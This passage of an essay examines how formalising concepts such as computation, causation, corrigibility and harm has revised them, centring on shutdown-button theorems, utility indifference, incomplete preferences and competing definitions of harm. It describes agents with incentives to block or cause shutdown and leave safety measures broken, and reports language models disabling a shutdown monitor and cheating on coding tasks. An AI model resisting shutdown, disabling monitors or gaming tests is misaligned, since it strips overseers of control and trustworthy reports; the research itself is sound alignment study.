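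He then imagined a philosopher who begins, "Imagine that Alice and Bob both want an apple", and an alignment researcher who is trying to code the example in Python. The researcher asks what "wanting" is. The philosopher calls it a feeling, then suggests a utility function when the researcher asks for mathematics. By this definition, Alice wants the apple if, other things being equal, she accepts trades that get her the apple and refuses trades that lose it. The philosopher objects that people don't always act in ways that get them what they want, and that wanting is not purely a matter of behaviour, but accepts the definition for now.

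A Python function needs inputs, so the researcher asks what Alice's utility function takes. In the standard treatment, it takes the variables in her world model. The philosopher explains that a world model is a probability distribution over variables that correspond to things in the world, which Alice updates as she learns more. But the rules for updating do not guarantee that any variable corresponds to anything. Something has to connect Alice's "apple" variable to an actual apple, and the researcher and philosopher would need to know what counts as an actual apple to say what that is. Without this connection, the right pattern of sensations might satisfy Alice even without an apple.

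One reader thought a critic could fairly call the researcher pedantic, because the philosopher was presumably going to ask about sharing, and any desirable object could have replaced the apple. The program could represent the apple as an object with one property, its owner, and give Alice a utility of 1 if she owns it and 0 otherwise. This code would run without a world model.

The reader is right about the philosopher's question, which a two-line program represents well enough. The difficulty returns when a robot in a kitchen has to act on the program. The robot must work out from camera images who owns the apple, and it could maximise Alice's utility by changing the record of ownership without giving her anything. How much a formal statement reveals therefore depends on its intended use. Only the first step of the dialogue, from a feeling to a pattern of trades, changes the concept of wanting.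 The later steps uncover gaps in other concepts that the analysis of wanting had relied on.

A formula can fit the examples that prompted it and still misdescribe the concept. *Math That Clicks* considers defining information about a hypothesis as an increase in one's confidence in it. This definition fits learning a friend's address, but it implies that astronomers lost information about Newton's theory when they saw that Mercury's orbit did not match it. The essay recommends listing requirements and proving that only one formula meets them. The information gained from an event of probability p should decrease as p rises, never be negative, be zero if the event was certain, and add up across independent events. Apart from the choice of unit, only −log₂ p meets all four requirements, which rules out 1 − p, the other measure that Bar-Hillel and Carnap kept. People who disagree about the formula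 can then debate the requirements in plain English.

### Objections to True Names

A commenter objected to Wentworth's claim about mutual information, saying that no real device leaks exactly zero information and that nobody could confirm it if one did. If two independent fair coins are each flipped three times and both land heads, heads, tails, an estimate based only on those flips would put their mutual information at about 0.92 bits, although the true value is zero. Wentworth replied that Goodhart's law is about proxies that fail in new circumstances, and that small errors do little harm. Suppose a proxy is never more than 0.1 away from the true value. It may overrate the option it favours by 0.1 and underrate the best option by 0.1, so the chosen option is at most 0.2 worse than the best one. Serious losses require a proxy that is far off for some options, and a powerful optimiser may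 well choose one of those.

The commenter answered that a finite sample doesn't put a limit on the error either. Wentworth replied that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will stop, but programmers still write programs that stop. The commenter responded that programmers can read their code, but engineers can't read the laws of physics in the same way. Wentworth seems right that approximate success is often enough, but the commenter is right that a proof that a design leaks nothing applies only to a device that behaves as the design assumes.

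A different commenter found a gap in the example itself. Suppose the secret is a single bit, the radio signal is the result of an unrelated coin flip, and the device draws extra power exactly when the two differ. Someone who observes only the radio signal or only the power meter learns nothing about the secret, but someone who observes both can work it out. Zero mutual information therefore protects a secret only if the engineer measures it between the secret and everything an opponent can observe, taken together. The exact definition makes it easy to check that two signals can reveal a secret jointly even when each reveals nothing alone, which is easy to miss in ordinary prose.

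Several commenters doubted that human values have a True Name at all. One argued that values are messy, and so is the line people draw between their real values and their biases. Wentworth replied that a concept usually looks messy until someone finds the right formulation. The economic value of a nail is complicated, but a competitive market in which makers have reputations will produce good nails, and economists have a clean theory of such markets. The market would be a "pointer" to value, because it leads to the right thing without describing it. He added that if many able people had strong incentives to find a clean formulation and failed, that would be evidence of real messiness. But he said few people have the skill to look, so there is little such evidence yet. This makes his position hard to refute at present, as another reader complained.

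The market analogy is weakest where people disagree about what the pointer should point to. One commenter explained that his preferences contradict one another and some may rest on false beliefs, so an AI can't simply satisfy them. If the AI does whatever he will endorse in hindsight, it can succeed by brainwashing him. Someone replied with an improvement, in which the AI would predict what the person would do without its help, consider small variations, and rate each by the person's approval beforehand or afterwards, whichever was lower. The proposer immediately saw that a series of reasonable-looking steps could still turn someone into a very different person. Trying to specify a procedure, even without mathematics, led them to distinguish approval beforehand from approval afterwards, which the phrase "what I would endorse" doesn't do.

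Another commenter expected a successful search for a formal definition to produce a concept with a new name. People who tried to define a group's "collective values" exactly have mostly proved that nothing fits the naive idea. Anyone who finds a useful related concept will probably want to call it something else, because people have misconceptions about the old term.

### A person with paper and pencil

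Mathematicians of the early twentieth century had an informal notion of a method that a person could follow by rote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), such an "effective" method has finitely many exact instructions, produces its result in finitely many steps, and requires only paper and pencil and no insight. Long multiplication is an example. The informal notion was enough for inventing methods, because others could see whether a method worked. But David Hilbert wanted an effective method for deciding whether any given formula of first-order logic is provable. To show that no such method exists, a mathematician has to prove something about all effective methods, including those that nobody has thought of.

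Alonzo Church proposed to identify the effectively calculable functions with those definable in his lambda calculus, a system that computes values by repeated substitution. He and Stephen Kleene proved that the lambda-definable functions were the same as the recursive functions, which came from a separate line of work. Church reported in a letter of November 1935 that Kurt Gödel regarded his proposal as "thoroughly unsatisfactory." Emil Post later complained that by calling the proposal a definition, Church had disguised a hypothesis that people needed to keep checking.

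There were good reasons for caution. An earlier candidate, the primitive recursive functions, included addition, multiplication and powers. But in 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann described a function that is not primitive recursive, even though anyone can calculate it by rote. A simple argument shows that many other candidates must fail too. Suppose somebody has an effective way of listing rules f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, each of which always gives an answer, and claims that the list covers every computable function. Define g(n) as fₙ(n) + 1. To calculate g(5), one applies the fifth rule to 5 and adds 1, so g is computable. But g differs from the first function at 1, from the second at 2, and so on, so it is not on the list. Church's definition avoids this problem because his system also contains procedures that never finish, and no effective method can separate these from the rest. People learned this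 about effective methods from formal work, and would have been very unlikely to learn it from familiar examples such as long multiplication.

Alan Turing's 1936 paper persuaded Gödel by describing a person doing a calculation. She writes symbols on squared paper. She can tell only finitely many symbols apart, take in only a limited number of squares at once, and move her eyes only a limited distance when she looks elsewhere. Her next step depends on the symbols in front of her and on her state of mind, and only finitely many states of mind matter. Her work can be broken down into steps that each change at most one symbol. Turing then showed that a simple machine can do any calculation she can. It has a paper tape divided into squares, and internal settings that take the place of her states of mind. If she can take in several squares at a glance, the machine scans them one by one. For readers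 who doubted that a state of mind resembles a setting, Turing imagined her writing herself a note after each step with instructions for continuing. The note and the symbols on the paper then determine what she does next.

This is the best historical case for doing the analysis first. Church had a formal definition that picked out the right functions and a theorem connecting it to another definition, but he still couldn't convince the leading expert. Turing convinced him with a description of how a clerk computes. When Turing learned of Church's definition, he proved it equivalent to his own, and the formal definitions others have offered since pick out the same functions. No formal result has forced logicians to revise Turing's description. That is almost all that strict separation requires.

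Turing did not complete his analysis of computation before the mathematics started. He wrote it to solve a mathematical problem, after other people had done years of formal work, and published it in the same paper as the Turing machine. The concept of computation may also not have been definite enough for anyone to analyse completely beforehand.

Georg Kreisel devised the squeezing argument, a way of proving that an informal concept and a formal one cover the same cases. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) traces it to a 1967 paper in which Kreisel applied it to logical validity. The argument uses two exact concepts, a narrow one that guarantees the informal concept applies and a broad one that applies whenever the informal concept does. For tall men, these could be "over seven feet" and "over five feet", but many men's heights fall between the two. If a theorem shows that everything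 under the broad concept also falls under the narrow one, the informal concept must cover the same cases as both.

In Kreisel's case, the informal concept is validity because of form, applied to arguments in first-order logic. If the conclusion can be derived from the premises by the standard rules, the argument is valid. If the argument is valid, then no reinterpretation of its terms as being about whole numbers makes the premises true and the conclusion false. And it is a theorem of logic that if no such reinterpretation exists, the conclusion can be derived from the premises by the standard rules.

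Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, points out that Kreisel's argument works only after someone has made the informal idea of validity more precise. Untrained people have no settled view about whether a contradiction implies everything, or whether "The cup contains water, so it contains H₂O" is a valid argument. There are several reasonable ways to answer such questions. Smith thinks the same is true of computation. "Can be computed" might mean by people or by machines, in a practical amount of time or in any amount, and under the actual laws of nature or others. Once logicians have settled on step-by-step calculation with no limit on time or paper, the concept is still informal, but Smith thinks it has exact boundaries.

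Stewart Shapiro (2006) argues in *Computability, Proof, and Open-Texture* that the notion of computability in use in the 1930s was not sharp, and that the work of Church, Turing and others helped to make it so. "Open texture" is Friedrich Waismann's term for the way a concept leaves unforeseen cases undecided. Gödel thought instead that a sharp concept had existed all along and that Turing had enabled people to see it clearly. Turing himself compared "systematic method" with "vegetable", a word that people understand well enough for everyday use but not for talking to greengrocers or microbiologists. On Shapiro's view, the formal work changed the concept itself and not just people's understanding of it. The historical record may not settle whether he or Gödel is right, because both views lead us to expect hesitation before 1936 and agreement afterwards. Either way, no one had a complete analysis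 of computability before the mathematicians formalized it.

We can also have the right formal definition without an analysis. Rescorla (2007), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, accepts that Church and Turing picked out the right functions but argues that accounts of computability based on Turing's work are circular. Turing's machines manipulate symbols, so someone has to say which number each string of symbols stands for, and not every notation is acceptable. Suppose we wrote a tick beside the number n whenever the nth program eventually stops. A machine could then tell which programs stop by looking for ticks, although no machine can do this in ordinary notation. To exclude such notations, we have to require that the notation be computable, which uses the concept we were trying to explain. An engineer may not mind, because a definition of benefit that gave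 the right answer in every case would be extremely useful even if it explained nothing.

When Turing formalized calculation, he could ignore that people employed to calculate also eat and sleep, because everyone agreed that this was no part of calculating. A formal definition of benefit can't rely on similar agreement, because people who argue about what benefits someone often disagree about which features of her life can be ignored.

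### Two rocks and one bottle

The usual first attempt to define causation is the lawyer's "but for" test, which says that one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break. But if she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later, so her throw fails the test. The problem is clear without mathematics, and philosophers had discussed similar cases for decades before Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a formal definition of causation in 2001.

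Halpern and Pearl represent a situation with variables and equations. For the bottle, five variables take the value 1 for yes and 0 for no: Suzy throws, Billy throws, Suzy's rock hits, Billy's rock hits, and the bottle breaks. Suzy's rock hits if she throws. Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's doesn't hit. The bottle breaks if either rock hits. To find out what would have happened in other circumstances, we set a variable to a chosen value, ignore its equation, and recalculate the others.

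Their definition keeps the "but for" test but lets us hold some other variables fixed while applying it. If we hold "Billy's rock hits" at 0, its actual value, and Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Without a further condition, Billy's throw would also count as a cause, because we could hold "Suzy throws" at 0, and then the bottle would break only if Billy threw. The 2001 definition therefore requires that, with the proposed cause in place and the held variables at the values we chose, the effect still occurs when we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values. Billy's throw doesn't meet this requirement, because if we hold "Suzy throws" at 0 and return "Billy's rock hits" to its actual value of 0, the bottle doesn't break.

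Writing out the equations also shows how much depends on the choice of variables. If the model includes only the two throws and the bottle, which breaks if anyone throws, then Suzy and Billy play the same part in it, so no definition that uses only the equations and the variables' values can tell them apart. People who answer "Suzy did it" are relying on the fact that her rock hit the bottle, so the model has to include that fact.

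In 2003 Mark Hopkins and Pearl published the counterexample behind the first revision. A prisoner dies if Ann loads Ben's gun and Ben fires it, or if Carl fires his own gun. In fact Ann loads Ben's gun, Ben does not fire, and Carl shoots the prisoner. Ann's loading the gun did not cause the death, because nobody fired that gun. But if we hold "Ben fires" at 1 and "Carl fires" at 0, the prisoner dies only if Ann loads the gun. No variable lies between Ann's action and the death that could be returned to its actual value, so the check has no effect, and Ann's loading the gun counts as a cause.

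Halpern and Pearl's 2005 version also requires the effect to still occur when we apply only some of the changes to the held variables and leave the others at their actual values. If we stop Carl from firing but leave Ben as he was, the prisoner lives even though Ann loaded the gun, so her action no longer counts as a cause. We can also get the right answer by keeping the 2001 definition and adding a variable for "Ben fires a loaded gun". If we return this variable to its actual value of 0, the prisoner lives, so the original check excludes Ann. The counterexample therefore shows that the definition and the model together gave a wrong answer, but not which of them needs to change.

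Halpern changed the definition again in 2015, both to simplify it and to deal with several counterexamples at once. In one of them, from the philosopher Brad Weslake, a lamp has three switches, each set to −1, 0 or 1, and is on when at least two of them match. Switch A is at 1, while B and C are both at −1. The lamp is on because B and C match, and A has nothing to do with it, but A's position counts as a cause under the 2005 definition. Under that definition, we may hold B at 1. The lamp is then on while A is at 1, because A and B match, but goes off if A moves to 0, because no two switches match. The stricter check doesn't rule A out, since with A at 1 the lamp is also on when B goes back to −1.

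Under the 2015 definition, we may hold variables fixed only at the values they actually had, so B and C have to stay at −1 and the lamp is on whatever value A takes. The new rule also gives the expected answers for Suzy, Billy and Ann. It has a less obvious consequence when lightning and a dropped match each start a fire that would have burned down the forest by itself. The 2005 definition counts each of them as a cause, while the 2015 definition counts only the two together. Ordinary usage doesn't clearly favour either answer.

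People found the failure of "but for" informally, and they used ordinary judgement to decide that Ann and switch A were not causes. But both of those cases came from work on the formal definitions. An unfired gun is not puzzling until somebody proposes a definition under which loading it causes a death, and a lamp with three-way switches looks like something a person would invent only while testing a formula. In the forest fire case, the definitions raised a question that ordinary usage had left open. Halpern and Pearl also had no complete analysis to transcribe, since philosophers had not agreed on a replacement for the "but for" test. A defender of strict separation could still say that the informal concept was fine throughout and that Halpern and Pearl transcribed it badly twice, but this is plausible only for Ann, whose innocence was never in doubt.

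Part of the history does fit the order of philosophy, then mathematics. MIRI's 2013 essay took as its model Pearl's work on inferring general causal relations from data, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure. That work did not require a definition of what caused a particular event, and researchers were using it while Halpern and Pearl were still revising theirs. For particular events, people went back and forth between cases and formulas for at least fourteen years, which is much closer to joint development. "Benefit the user" depends partly on this less settled notion of causation, because a chatbot has benefited someone only if it caused her to be better off. Anyone who defines harm in terms of causation also has to choose a version of this notion.

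## What did researchers learn by formalising shutdown and harm?

Computation and causation were old concepts when researchers formalised them. Willingness to be shut down is a new one, and the researchers who named it formalised part of it in the same paper. Informally, it means that an AI should let people switch it off and should keep the switch working. Harm is a much older concept, but two groups published competing formal definitions of it in 2022. For both concepts, we can ask whether someone found each revision by thinking about a case or by deriving it from a formula.

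### Five requirements for an off switch

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an AI "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. Such an AI tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault. It also preserves people's ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. They expected few agents to behave like this by default, because an agent with almost any goal will achieve more of it by continuing to run.

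They then turned to a smaller problem, an agent with a shutdown button, and wrote down five requirements for its utility function. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button. It should have no incentive to prevent the button from being pressed, and no incentive to cause it to be pressed. It should build other agents only if they obey the button too. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal goal.

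Besides being more exact, the second list differs from the first in two ways. It adds a ban on the agent causing its own shutdown, which makes sense once shutdown is an outcome that has a numerical value, because an agent that valued shutdown highly might do something alarming just to make people press the button. It also drops the duty to repair a broken button, and Soares and colleagues gave no reason for this. Neither change came from a theorem, but the attempt to write requirements for a utility function seems to have prompted the addition. The omission is an example of what MIRI had warned about two years earlier, that people tend to leave things out as they turn philosophy into mathematics.

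### Paying an agent not to care

The best-known attempt to meet the requirements began with a thought experiment in Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), in which someone keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of trouble. The threat only gives the AI a reason to seize the detonator, unless the AI is indifferent to the explosion. Soares and colleagues examined a formula meant to make an agent indifferent to its shutdown button.

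Suppose, for example, that continuing to run is worth 10 to the agent, shutdown is worth 2, and people will press the button with probability 0.5. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If it can disable the button by giving up 1, it gets 9 for certain, so it disables the button. Adding a bonus of 8 for shutting down makes both outcomes worth 10. Disabling the button would then reduce the agent's total from 10 to 9, so it leaves the button alone.

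But suppose the button's wire has come loose, and repairing it would reduce the agent's utility by 0.1. The agent gets 10 if it ignores the wire and 9.9 if it repairs it, whether or not anyone presses the button, so it leaves the wire loose. Soares and colleagues proved that an indifferent agent will not give up any utility, however little, to change the probability of shutdown in either direction. In the informal idea, letting people use the switch and keeping it in working order were parts of one attitude. The derivation showed that an agent can do the first without the second, because the bonus that removes the motive for sabotage also removes the motive for maintenance.

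A fixed bonus stops working if the agent's prospects improve. Once running on is worth 15, the agent has a reason to resist shutdown again. The formula therefore recalculates the bonus as the expected value of running on minus the expected value of shutting down. This creates a worse problem, because the agent loses its reason to make shutdown safe. Suppose it is writing software for cranes on a building site, and making them stop when someone presses the button would reduce the value of running on from 10 to 9.9. If the cranes keep moving after the agent has shut down, shutdown is worth −100 instead of 2. With safe cranes, the bonus is 7.9, so the agent gets 9.9 whether or not it is shut down. With unsafe cranes, the bonus rises to 110, so the agent gets 10 in either case and therefore leaves the cranes unsafe. Under the fixed bonus of 8, shutdown with unsafe cranes would have been worth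 −92, and the agent would have given up the 0.1 to make them safe.

Another derivation showed that the agent may arrange its own shutdown. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It could build an arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of continuing to run, given that the button is unpressed, is 10. The formula raises the value of shutdown to match, so building the arm is worth 10, compared with 5 for only watching the toss. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. They thought a different treatment of what would have happened otherwise might prevent it.

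They were less hopeful about the cranes, because that problem reveals a conflict between two of their requirements. If the agent must ensure that its successors can be shut down but otherwise maximise its normal goal, someone has to decide how much of that goal it should give up. Without a limit, the agent could spend vast resources repeatedly checking that it can shut down. Formalising corrigibility showed that this trade-off has to be specified, which the informal account had not done.

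Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, later found that a cruder version of the bonus, which compensates the agent only once it has reached the button, can leave the agent with a reason to avoid reaching it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, then proved that indifference works under certain conditions, mainly that the person in charge stays vigilant and can still shut down the agent along with any subagents. Vigilance here roughly means that she switches the agent off whenever what she has seen makes stopping look better than continuing. These conditions, which came out of the proof, make safe shutdown depend on the overseer as well as on the AI.

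### Thornley's three theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) narrowed the concept. He wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He did not require it to repair the button or build obedient successors. He also reasoned about preferences without assuming that a utility function represents them, so his theorems cover more kinds of agent.

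In his first theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, try to stop it from being pressed, or try to get it pressed. Under six conditions, an agent that prefers to keep running will reliably try to stop the button from being pressed, and one that prefers to shut down will reliably try to get it pressed. One of the conditions is that the agent doesn't mind tampering with the button as such. The second theorem is more informative, since most people could have guessed the first.

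Suppose an agent may have a short life or a long one, and may discover from 0 to 5 facts in either. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer among lives of the same length. Suppose its preferences are also complete, meaning that it either ranks any two options or regards them as exactly equal, and transitive, meaning that if it finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, it finds A at least as good as C. If a short life with 3 facts exactly equals a long life with 3 facts, a long life with 4 must be better than that short life, and a long life with 2 must be worse. Each short life can therefore equal at most one long life, so at most 6 of the 36 pairs of a short and a long life can be ties. In at least 30 pairs, the agent prefers one life to the other and so, by the first theorem, has a reason to interfere with the button.

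The third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to prevent a shutdown. For example, a useful fact-finder should prefer discovering 101 facts tomorrow to discovering 50 today. If it is also indifferent between shutting down tonight and running for another day in which it discovers nothing, it will give up 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown tonight and discover 101 tomorrow.

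These derivations showed that asking a competent machine not to mind being switched off is more demanding than it had seemed. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* offers a way out by distinguishing two meanings of "doesn't mind". Someone choosing between two envelopes with three dollar bills in each is indifferent, and one more bill in either envelope would decide the choice. Someone who can't choose between becoming an accountant and becoming a clown may remain undecided after the accountant's salary goes up a little. Thornley calls this second condition a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps has incomplete preferences, so the second theorem doesn't apply to it.

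Thornley proposed training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length, with a gap between any two lives of different lengths. Suppose an agent can leave its shutdown button alone or block it. If it leaves the button alone, it gets 1 now, plus 2 more if it survives to the next step. If it blocks the button, it gets 0 now and the same 2 if it survives, but its chance of survival rises from 10% to 90%. An ordinary maximiser expects 1.2 from leaving the button alone and 1.8 from blocking it, so it blocks. Thornley's agent compares short lives with short lives (1 against 0) and long lives with long lives (3 against 2). It leaves the button alone because that is better in both comparisons.

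Both methods contributed to this revision. Thornley used everyday cases to illustrate the difference between indifference and a gap, but the theorem had identified completeness as a condition worth giving up.

### Objections to the gaps

John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that agents with incomplete preferences will make choices that leave them worse off by their own standards. For example, someone with no preference between working as an accountant and working as a clown might swap a well-paid accounting job for a clown job, and then swap that for a worse-paid accounting job. Sami Petersen replied in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* with theorems showing that such agents can avoid this, for instance by refusing any option worse than one they have already turned down.

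This defence may have drawbacks. In the discussion of *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, readers considered what Petersen calls "trammelling", in which an agent's past choices gradually fill in its gaps until it behaves as if its preferences were complete. Such an agent might settle on a plan in which nobody presses the button, and then protect that plan. Decision theorists have found another drawback. According to *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), agents with incomplete preferences over a rich enough set of outcomes can't satisfy two attractive principles at once, a conflict that only a derivation could have revealed. The first principle is the condition on mixing lotteries that von Neumann and Morgenstern used. The second is that nobody should prefer one lottery to another unless some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second.

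Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, went on to prove that his condition, together with some others, produces an agent that maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of life is. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents towards this by lowering their reward when they repeatedly chose lives of the same length. Ignoring how likely each length is can have odd results. Suppose shutdown tonight is almost certain, and one plan earns 3 today and nothing tomorrow, while another earns 1 today and 10 tomorrow. An agent that gives both lengths equal weight chooses the second plan, though it will almost certainly be shut down before it earns the 10. A commenter on Thornley's 2024 proposal objected more broadly that if we could make an AI care this much about very unlikely situations, there would be simpler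 ways to make it safe.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions how Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness. In a small grid world, an agent collects coins and can extend the game from two steps to five by moving onto a button. Cullen and colleagues compare the agent's coins with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. Suppose the short game allows one coin and the long game two. An agent that chooses each length half the time and plays perfectly gets full marks, with an average of 1.5 coins. If the long game allowed 100 coins, the agent would still get full marks while averaging 50.5, whereas an ordinary agent would collect 100. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues know their measure differs from everyday usefulness. The example also shows that how long an agent runs is an imperfect proxy for what people care about. People want an agent to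 accept a shutdown they have ordered, but they may be happy for it to run longer by recharging its battery.

Thorstad's main objection to the theorems is that a request to shut down can change what an agent prefers. In his thought experiment, his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it than not, but once told to drop it, he prefers to drop it and does. Thornley's first theorem covers what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to shut down. Thorstad adds the request to the model, arguing that it is evidence that continuing may be dangerous and that an agent that respects people's wishes will not be indifferent between obeying the request and evading it. Thornley had already argued that we can't be confident of training a sufficiently general and strong aversion to tampering, because there are too many ways to tamper. Thorstad answers that only an agent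 already willing to cause a catastrophe and defy a plain request would need that special training. The dispute is now about what preferences trained systems are likely to have, which no theorem on either side can settle.

Thorstad also dropped the ban on causing shutdown, since he saw nothing obviously wrong with an agent that encourages people to turn it off before it does something catastrophic. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, had gone further and proposed giving an AI the goal of being shut down. If it escaped human control, it would switch itself off. They acknowledged that such an AI might manipulate people into shutting it down, but thought the danger less serious than Soares and colleagues did. These revisions came from informal argument and removed a ban that the formal list of 2015 had introduced.

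### Corrigibility divides into several concepts

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proved that no single reward function can meet all five requirements across a class of environments in which the agent can switch itself off or tamper with its own rewards, and the reward function gives positive scores to some catastrophes. Nayebi replaced the single function with five, in order of priority: waiting for a person's decision, keeping the switch available, telling the truth, limiting side effects and doing the task. They are weighted so that no gain on a lower priority can make up for failing at a higher one. In the one-round version, waiting earns +1 on the top priority and every other move earns −1, so the theorem that the best agent always waits is unsurprising.

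The formula for the second priority penalises any expected change in whether the switch works, so an assistant that repairs a broken switch loses exactly as much as one that breaks a working switch. Under the 2015 account, an assistant should tend to repair the switch, but this formula discourages it from doing so.

Nayebi also showed that corrigibility and benefit are independent. An assistant may defer perfectly to a careless overseer who approves harmful actions, and another may do a great deal of good while ignoring its off switch. These cases are easy to describe without the formal proof, but only a derivation could establish Nayebi's result that no method can determine, for every agent, whether it will ever misbehave. For any computer program, one can build an agent that misbehaves if the program ever stops and otherwise does nothing. A method that worked for every agent could therefore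 also determine which programs stop, and no method can do that. Inspectors can still check an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps, or prove that one particular design is safe. The term "provably corrigible" therefore has to mean something narrower than its plain English suggests.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gave a new definition of corrigibility. A goal is corrigible if the agent's best actions for achieving it would stay the same even if the goal were certain to survive every correction that people send through the approved channels. An agent with such a goal has nothing to gain by avoiding corrections. Hudson then showed how to convert almost any goal into a corrigible one. Suppose a robot can walk straight to its target or first make a detour to disable the shutdown signal, and can accept or refuse any signal that arrives. Walking straight there is worth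 10 if the robot refuses signals and 6 if it accepts them, since it may not arrive. The detour is worth 9. Hudson's method scores each route as if the robot refused all signals, then adds a small bonus, say 0.1, for accepting them. Walking straight there and accepting now scores 10.1, more than any other option.

The definition distinguishes corrigibility from two related properties. An interruptible agent also lets people stop it in the middle of an action, and a recursively corrigible one creates only agents that are recursively corrigible themselves. Hudson proved that if the agent has a wide enough choice of actions, its goal can be interruptible only if it rewards the action itself, regardless of the consequences that actually follow. It is hard to see how anyone could have learned that from examples. Hudson also tried the method on three language models, using coding tasks that they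 could pass only by cheating, with a monitor that would shut them down if it caught them. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time, but this fell to 1% when the prompt gave them the converted goal. The converted goal made them easier to stop, but they still tried to cheat about 92% of the time.

### Two definitions of harm

Philosophers had discussed harm informally long before 2022, and a common view among them is that an act harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned this view into a formula in *Counterfactual harm*. They compare the agent's action with a default action, such as giving no treatment. Given what the agent did and how it turned out, harm is the average amount by which the person would have been better off under the default, counting cases in which she would have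 been worse off as zero. They define benefit the same way, using how much worse off she would have been under the default.

Their main example has two treatments for a disease from which half of all patients recover unaided. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% recover in total. Treatment 2 also has an 80% recovery rate, but it kills the other 20% through an unpredictable allergic reaction. Half of the patients it kills would have recovered without it, so its harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, while the harm of treatment 1 is 0. The benefit is 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2, so benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both.

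The example is a thought experiment with some arithmetic, and a description in plain English is enough to show how the treatments differ. The formal statement makes it easier to notice that a utility function that depends only on whether patients recover must rate the treatments equally, as would a trial that only counted recoveries. Someone who minds causing a death more than failing to prevent one therefore needs to give harm a separate weight.

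In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) define harm in terms of causation. They give each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and choose a default utility, the level the person could normally expect. Roughly, an act harms someone if the outcome's utility is below the default and the act, as opposed to some alternative, caused that outcome instead of a better one. They use a version of the Halpern–Pearl definition of causation.

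The two approaches differ in cases of pre-emption. Suppose a nurse gives a patient a fatal overdose, and a second nurse would have done the same if the first hadn't. If the default is to do nothing, the patient would have died anyway, so the formula of Richens and colleagues gives a harm of zero. They offer the formula for simple settings with a single outcome, and this case needs a richer model. On the causal definition, the first nurse harmed the patient because her overdose caused the death, as Suzy's rock broke the bottle.

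Failing to benefit someone is a different problem. A rich man who considers giving a stranger £1,000 and decides against it hasn't harmed her. A doctor who withholds a cheap cure from a dying patient plausibly has. If inaction is the default action, the first formula gives zero harm in both cases, because each man took the default action. Richens and colleagues could make treatment the default for doctors, but someone would then have to say what doctors owe their patients. The causal definition puts that judgement into the default utility. Suppose the stranger's life is worth 0.5 without the gift and 0.6 with it. If her default is 0.5, the rich man did no harm, because she isn't below it. If the patient's default is 0.8 and death is worth 0, the doctor did harm.

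Neither formula sets the default, so people who disagree about what the rich owe to strangers will still disagree about harm, though they will know that the default is the number they disagree about. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern supported their definition mostly with thought experiments and acknowledged that it was close to one the philosopher Thomas Bontly had already proposed. The formal work added an exact account of "caused", which leaves some cases unsettled, such as the forest fire that lightning and a dropped match each start.

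A later revision to the definition of harm came from the needs of people building a system, rather than from a thought experiment or a theorem. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) deals with software that shortens the list of answers an expert can choose from, for example by offering a radiologist three possible diagnoses instead of ten. Richens and colleagues would compare the answer she gave with the software to the one she would have given without it. The later definition reverses this, comparing the answer she gave on her own to the one she would have given with the software. She can count as harmed only if her own answer was right. Because the comparison starts from unaided answers, designers can use records of experts working alone to limit the harm before anyone uses the system.

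### Was the first analysis careless?

A defender of strict separation can reply that these revisions prove little, because nobody had completed an analysis of corrigibility before formalising it. Soares and colleagues said they weren't sure what corrigible behaviour involved. On this view, a careful philosopher would have found all of these points given enough time, since everyday examples reveal them. A manager who asks an employee to keep the fire exits clear expects him to spend some time on it, but not all day, so anyone could have asked how much an AI should give up to keep its shutdown switch working. People can find preferential gaps by thinking about careers, and Thorstad's example of a dog is enough to show that a request may change what an agent prefers.

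The defender can cite even the most striking derivations as support. An agent that shuts itself down when a coin lands tails violates a requirement that was already on the list, so the calculation exposed a bad formula without changing the concept. For the repair duty, the informal account was better than several of the later formal ones, and a researcher who had kept it in mind would have noticed that Nayebi's formula penalises repairs.

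Thornley's second theorem is harder to explain away. Each of its demands sounds reasonable, and they conflict only when we consider all the pairs of short and long lives together. No single pair shows the conflict, since an agent can always be indifferent between one short life and one long one. The proof is short enough to give in plain words, so a philosopher might have found it without symbols. But able people never spent a long period studying corrigibility purely informally, so we can't tell from the history whether they would have found it.

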